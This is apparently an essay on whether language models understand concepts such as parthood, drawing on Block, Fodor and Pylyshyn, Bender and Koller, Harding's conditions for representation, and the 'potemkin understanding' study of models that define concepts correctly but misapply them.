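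A researcher who blames the multiple-choice format for a model's failures on part-whole relations should predict that the model will do well on open-ended questions, even with invented words, and that it will still reject the claim that a car is part of a wheel. If accuracy rises only for familiar pairs in the usual order, the new format has probably let the model answer by association.

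## Does understanding require a particular internal structure?

Understanding probably doesn't require the internal structure that people have, but correct answers alone don't seem to be enough, because a machine could in principle look them all up. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what else to require, and the choice affects how much a successful probe can show.

### A machine with every answer stored

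*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) rejects the simplest view, that a system understands if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it, but explains the view's appeal. Suppose we meet Martians, learn their languages, write for their journals and enjoy their films. Psychologists then discover that Martians process information quite differently from us. Block argues that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent.

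Block uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the possession of thought or reason. He opposes the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He words this view in terms of "capacity" because a paralysed person, or someone pretending to be stupid, can be intelligent without giving such replies. He then describes a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence.

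Block imagines a machine that converses by looking up its replies. The number of conversations people could type in an hour is finite, because English has finitely many words. A large team records the conversations in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge replies with C, and the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B and C. It can respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

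Nobody could build this machine. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the view is a claim about what intelligence is, so a counterexample only has to be conceivable to refute it. A defender could add that the system must find its answers without a search that grows exponentially. But that is a condition on what happens inside the system, so adding it means giving up the original view.

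Block's argument seems right, but it excludes only one kind of internal process, and he admits that he can't say what richer kind intelligence needs. Millière and Rathkopf deny that a lookup table of sums is competent because it could not handle new cases, but that reason doesn't apply to Block's table, which already covers every case. To exclude his table too, we have to require that competence come from a process more general than retrieving stored answers.

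Actual language models are much too small to work like Block's machine. Some can answer questions about families whose members have random three-letter names. There are 17,576 such names, so there are about 5.4 trillion ways to give different names to a family of three, or about 200 for every weight in a model with 27 billion weights. A model that does well on a random sample of these families can't be looking up the answers. It could still be using a shortcut, since many methods are more general than a table but less general than a concept of kinship.

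### John loves Mary

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, hold that thought requires representations built from parts that a mind can recombine. Their best-known argument starts from the observation that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They call this *systematicity*. Like Chomsky's competence, it concerns what a mind can do, whether or not it actually does so. For example, a person who can think that a wheel is part of a car can also think that a car is part of a wheel, and reject it as false.

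Their explanation is that the thought has separate parts for John, Mary and loving, and that its content depends on those parts and how they are arranged. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* notes that the content of "Mary loves John" depends on the content of "loves" but not on that of "neighbor". A mind with the parts and a way of arranging them can form both thoughts. By contrast, a neural network could have one unit that switches on for "John loves Mary" and another for "Mary loves John". We could delete the second unit without affecting the first. Such a network might handle both thoughts, but its design doesn't explain why minds that can form one can always form the other.

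*Systematicity redux* presents the challenge to neural networks as a dilemma. If they can't explain systematicity, they are inadequate as a theory of the mind. If they explain it by implementing a "language of thought", a system of structured mental symbols, they are not an alternative to the language-of-thought theory.

Neural network researchers replied that networks can have structured representations. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed to many earlier attempts to build them. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several later proposals, including Paul Smolensky's from 1990. Smolensky assigns a vector to each person and each role, and puts a person in a role by multiplying every number in the person's vector by every number in the role's vector. Suppose John is (1, 0), Mary is (0, 1), the role of loving is (1, 0)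 and the role of being loved is (0, 1).

| Thought | Adding the people's vectors | Combining people with roles, then adding |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Mary loves John | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0) |

Simple addition loses the difference between the two thoughts, but the second method keeps it. The second method uses the same four vectors for both thoughts, so a network that can represent one this way has everything it needs to represent the other.

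*On being systematically connectionist* found it generally unclear whether such models met the challenge. A network that uses Smolensky's scheme might simply be implementing a language of thought, and a network need not learn the scheme.

These doubts matter less for our question than for Fodor and Pylyshyn's. They wanted to explain why human thought is systematic, whereas we want to know whether a particular model can represent parthood. If training has taught a model to combine any name with any role, it has that ability, whether or not we call the result a language of thought. Systematicity is still a useful test, because a model that accepts "a wheel is part of a car" but can't represent "a car is part of a wheel" well enough to reject it has at best stored a fact.

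### Can text alone give words meaning?

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They imagined an octopus that eavesdrops on two people and learns to use their words correctly. As Piantadosi and Hill summarise the problem in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), the octopus's skill with the word "coconut" would not help it work out which object is a coconut. It knows which other words go with "coconut", but it has never connected any of these words with objects.

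Piantadosi and Hill reply that this argument assumes words get their meaning from the things they refer to. "Justice" refers to no particular object, and people can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend on the stamps we have seen. A country could make its stamps from clear glass, or sell them only online, and we would still recognise them as stamps. Something is a stamp, roughly, because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, known as *conceptual role* theory, the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts.

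Text contains evidence of these relations because people with the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They concede that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like, and that experience of the world would enrich a model's concepts. They conclude that we can't tell what a model means from its design or training data, and that we have to examine how its internal states relate to each other.

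Parthood is a fairly good case for their view, because nobody can point to parthood the way one can point to a coconut. Much of the concept consists of inferences. If a wheel is part of a car, for example, then the car isn't part of the wheel, and any part of the wheel is also part of the car. But "is younger than" obeys the same two rules. To tell the two relations apart, a model also has to connect parthood with other concepts. For instance, a mechanic can remove a part, and a car weighs more than its wheel. A model can learn these connections from text too.

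It is harder to see how connections among words could link "wheel" to actual wheels. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that a conceptual-role theory can cover properties of the world either by adding a separate account of reference or by counting relations that extend beyond the model.

On one account of reference, people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community that uses the name. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) suggest that language models' words may refer to things in the same way, through the community that wrote their training text. *Agentic Large Language Models*, which summarises their argument, also cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

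Bender and Koller's argument therefore seems to count more against a model's understanding of "wheel" than against its understanding of "is part of". A model could have no connection to real wheels and still reason correctly about what follows if one thing is part of another.

### Different from people, but general

Millière and Rathkopf object to *mechanistic chauvinism*, their term for the tendency to assume that when a model succeeds by a method people don't use, that method must not be general. They argue that a model that has learned a general procedure for addition is competent at addition even if no human adds that way.

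*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a real example of such a procedure, which Claude 3.5 uses to add 36 and 59. One mechanism estimates that the sum is about 92, while others compute its last digit, 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, but they treat these as a guide to what to look for, not as requirements. An opponent could object that the human method is the only standard we have, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from text written by humans. But if we define an ability partly by the biological material that produces it, no computer can have it, and experiments become pointless.

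This seems right, but it doesn't make every unusual method a good one. A model that relied only on an estimate and the last digit would give the wrong answer whenever its estimate was off by more than 5. Predicting those errors and then finding them would be a real objection to the method, but merely pointing out that people carry digits would not.

### When has a probe found a representation?

Harding proposes three conditions for saying that a model's activation vectors represent a property. The conditions don't require the representation to take a particular form. We might apply them, for example, to a probe that classifies "wheel, car" as part and whole.

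| Condition | What it requires | What to look for in the wheel–car case |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The vectors carry information about the property | The probe succeeds on new pairs |
| Use | The model uses this information in its task | Removing it makes the model confuse parts with kinds |
| Misrepresentation | A vector can get the property wrong | Correcting the vector corrects the model's answer |

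A successful probe establishes the first condition and sets a minimum for how much information there is:

information ≥ H − L

Here H is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vector, and L is the probe's average loss, both in bits. With two equally common relations, H is 1. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for every new pair, L is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15, so the vectors contain at least about 0.85 bits of information about the label. But a probe that relied on "wheel" alone would give the same figure.

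To test the second condition, researchers change the vector so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the relation, while probes for other properties give nearly the same results. They can't try every probe, so Harding suggests training several and treating them as a sample. The model's answers must then get worse in an expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and assigns 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are". If removing information about grammatical number changes these to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the change affected something else.

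Researchers could ask a model whether a wheel is a part of a car or a kind of car. If removing information about the relation from the model's vectors moves it from a confident "part" to an even split between "part" and "kind", that is good evidence that the model uses the information. But the vectors may encode only that wheels are typical components. If every part in the data is a typical component, removing one piece of information also removes the other. Harding's remedy for correlated properties is to test cases that have one property without the other. For example, a wheel is a typical component in both "wheel, car" and "spoke, wheel", but in the second pair it is the whole.

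The third condition lets researchers explain errors. In the invented vectors from the first section, the first number tracked the relation and the second the topic. Suppose the vector for "spoke, wheel" is (−0.5, 6), from which the probe estimates only an 18% chance that the relation is part–whole, and the model answers that a spoke is a kind of wheel. Researchers then change only the first number, to 1. If the model now answers that a spoke is part of a wheel, the original vector had misrepresented the relation. If the answer doesn't change, the mistake probably arises elsewhere.

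*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts conditions similar to Harding's first two but rejects the third. It argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so a test for representation need not require that misrepresentation be possible. Even if that is right, a correction that repairs an answer is still strong evidence that the model uses the information.

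Gawin's study of BERT tested only the first condition. Harding's conditions are also relative to a task that the researchers choose. A model could represent parthood by all three conditions when it classifies familiar objects and still fail with invented ones, so meeting them does not show that it has an abstract concept of parthood.

### Three grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz begin with the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. They distinguish three grades of understanding by what a model connects. The last column applies their grades to parthood.

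| Grade | What the model connects | Parthood example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing or property | One feature for "is part of", "belongs to" and "is a component of" |
| State of the world | Concepts, to form facts | Wheels are parts of cars |
| Principled | Many facts, through one rule | A part of a part is a part, whatever the objects |

Their main example of the first grade is a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its own physical form, the model said it was the bridge. So the feature both responds to the model's input and affects its output. By this standard, a probe's success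 alone would not establish even the first grade.

For the second grade, they use the model trained on moves from the board game Othello. When researchers changed its internal record of a piece, it chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. But near the end of a game, the model seemed to rely less on its record of the board, perhaps because simpler rules were enough.

The third grade has the clearest mechanism, which comes from the small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on clock-like addition. It gives the remainder after division by 113, so for 55 + 71 the answer is 13. The network treats each number as a rotation around a circle and adds the rotations. In effect, it gives each possible answer c a score at several frequencies k:

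score = cos(2πk(55 + 71 − c) / 113)

For c = 13, the difference is 113, a whole number of turns, so the score is 1 at every frequency. At k = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores almost as high, at 0.998. At k = 20, 14 scores only 0.44, but another wrong answer, 30, scores 0.998. Adding the scores across frequencies gives 13 clearly the highest total. The network used five frequencies, and its method worked for sums outside its training data.

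It is less clear that this network understands addition. It has never had to count anything and can add only with this one divisor. Beckmann and Queloz treat a compact general rule as the highest grade of understanding, but someone who agrees with Bender and Koller would say that the network has only mastered a pattern among symbols. Defining understanding as grasping connections largely settles that dispute in advance.

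Beckmann and Queloz stress a different problem, that large models use a "motley mix" of mechanisms at once. Researchers have found a mechanism that handles the logical form of syllogisms, but mechanisms that respond to content can overwhelm it. A model is less likely to accept a valid argument if it concludes that apples are institutions than if it concludes that apples are fruits. People also rely on shortcuts, though Beckmann and Queloz think people are better than models at overriding them. So even if a model has a general mechanism for parthood, it may not use that mechanism for a given question.

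### Models that define a concept and misapply it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) reports many cases in which models defined a concept correctly but failed to apply it. In one, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem rhyme, but then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft". When asked separately, it answered that the two words do not rhyme.

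"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. A student who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every misunderstanding people actually have. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, they may answer the same questions correctly without understanding the concept. The paper calls this a *potemkin*, after the fake villages.

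They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones. In a separate test, they asked a model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model which it was. The table gives error rates for four of the models. The paper doubles the rates for classification and self-disagreement so that 100% means chance, but the table shows them before doubling.

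| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing | Disagreeing with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts are often incoherent as well as wrong. GPT-4o's rhyme looks more like inconsistent access, since the model had the relevant information but did not use it while writing. Inconsistency can't fully explain the errors, though, because DeepSeek-R1 was almost always consistent yet got about half of the edits wrong. It may have consistently misunderstood some concepts, or the tasks may have required something else, such as counting syllables. The researchers gave examples of mistakes they thought no person who understood the concept would make, but did not report human scores on the same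 tasks.

They also checked whether a definition alone was too weak a test. When they also required four correct classifications, the share of cases in which a model then answered all ten further questions correctly rose from 0.19 to 0.40. That is still low, but a model that is right 90% of the time on each question would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

The error rates show that a correct definition is much weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a student, but they don't show that these models had no understanding of the concepts. These models are also old, and AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics. The remaining question is therefore what a given decoding result shows, not whether any model can reason with relations.

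Decoding could help explain errors like these. Suppose a model defines parthood correctly but answers that a car is part of a wheel. If a probe that has passed Harding's tests reads the correct relation from the vectors, the model probably has the information but doesn't use it in this answer. If the probe reads the wrong relation, and correcting the vector corrects the answer, the model has misrepresented this case. If the probe finds nothing, the information may be missing, or the model may encode it in a way the probe can't read.
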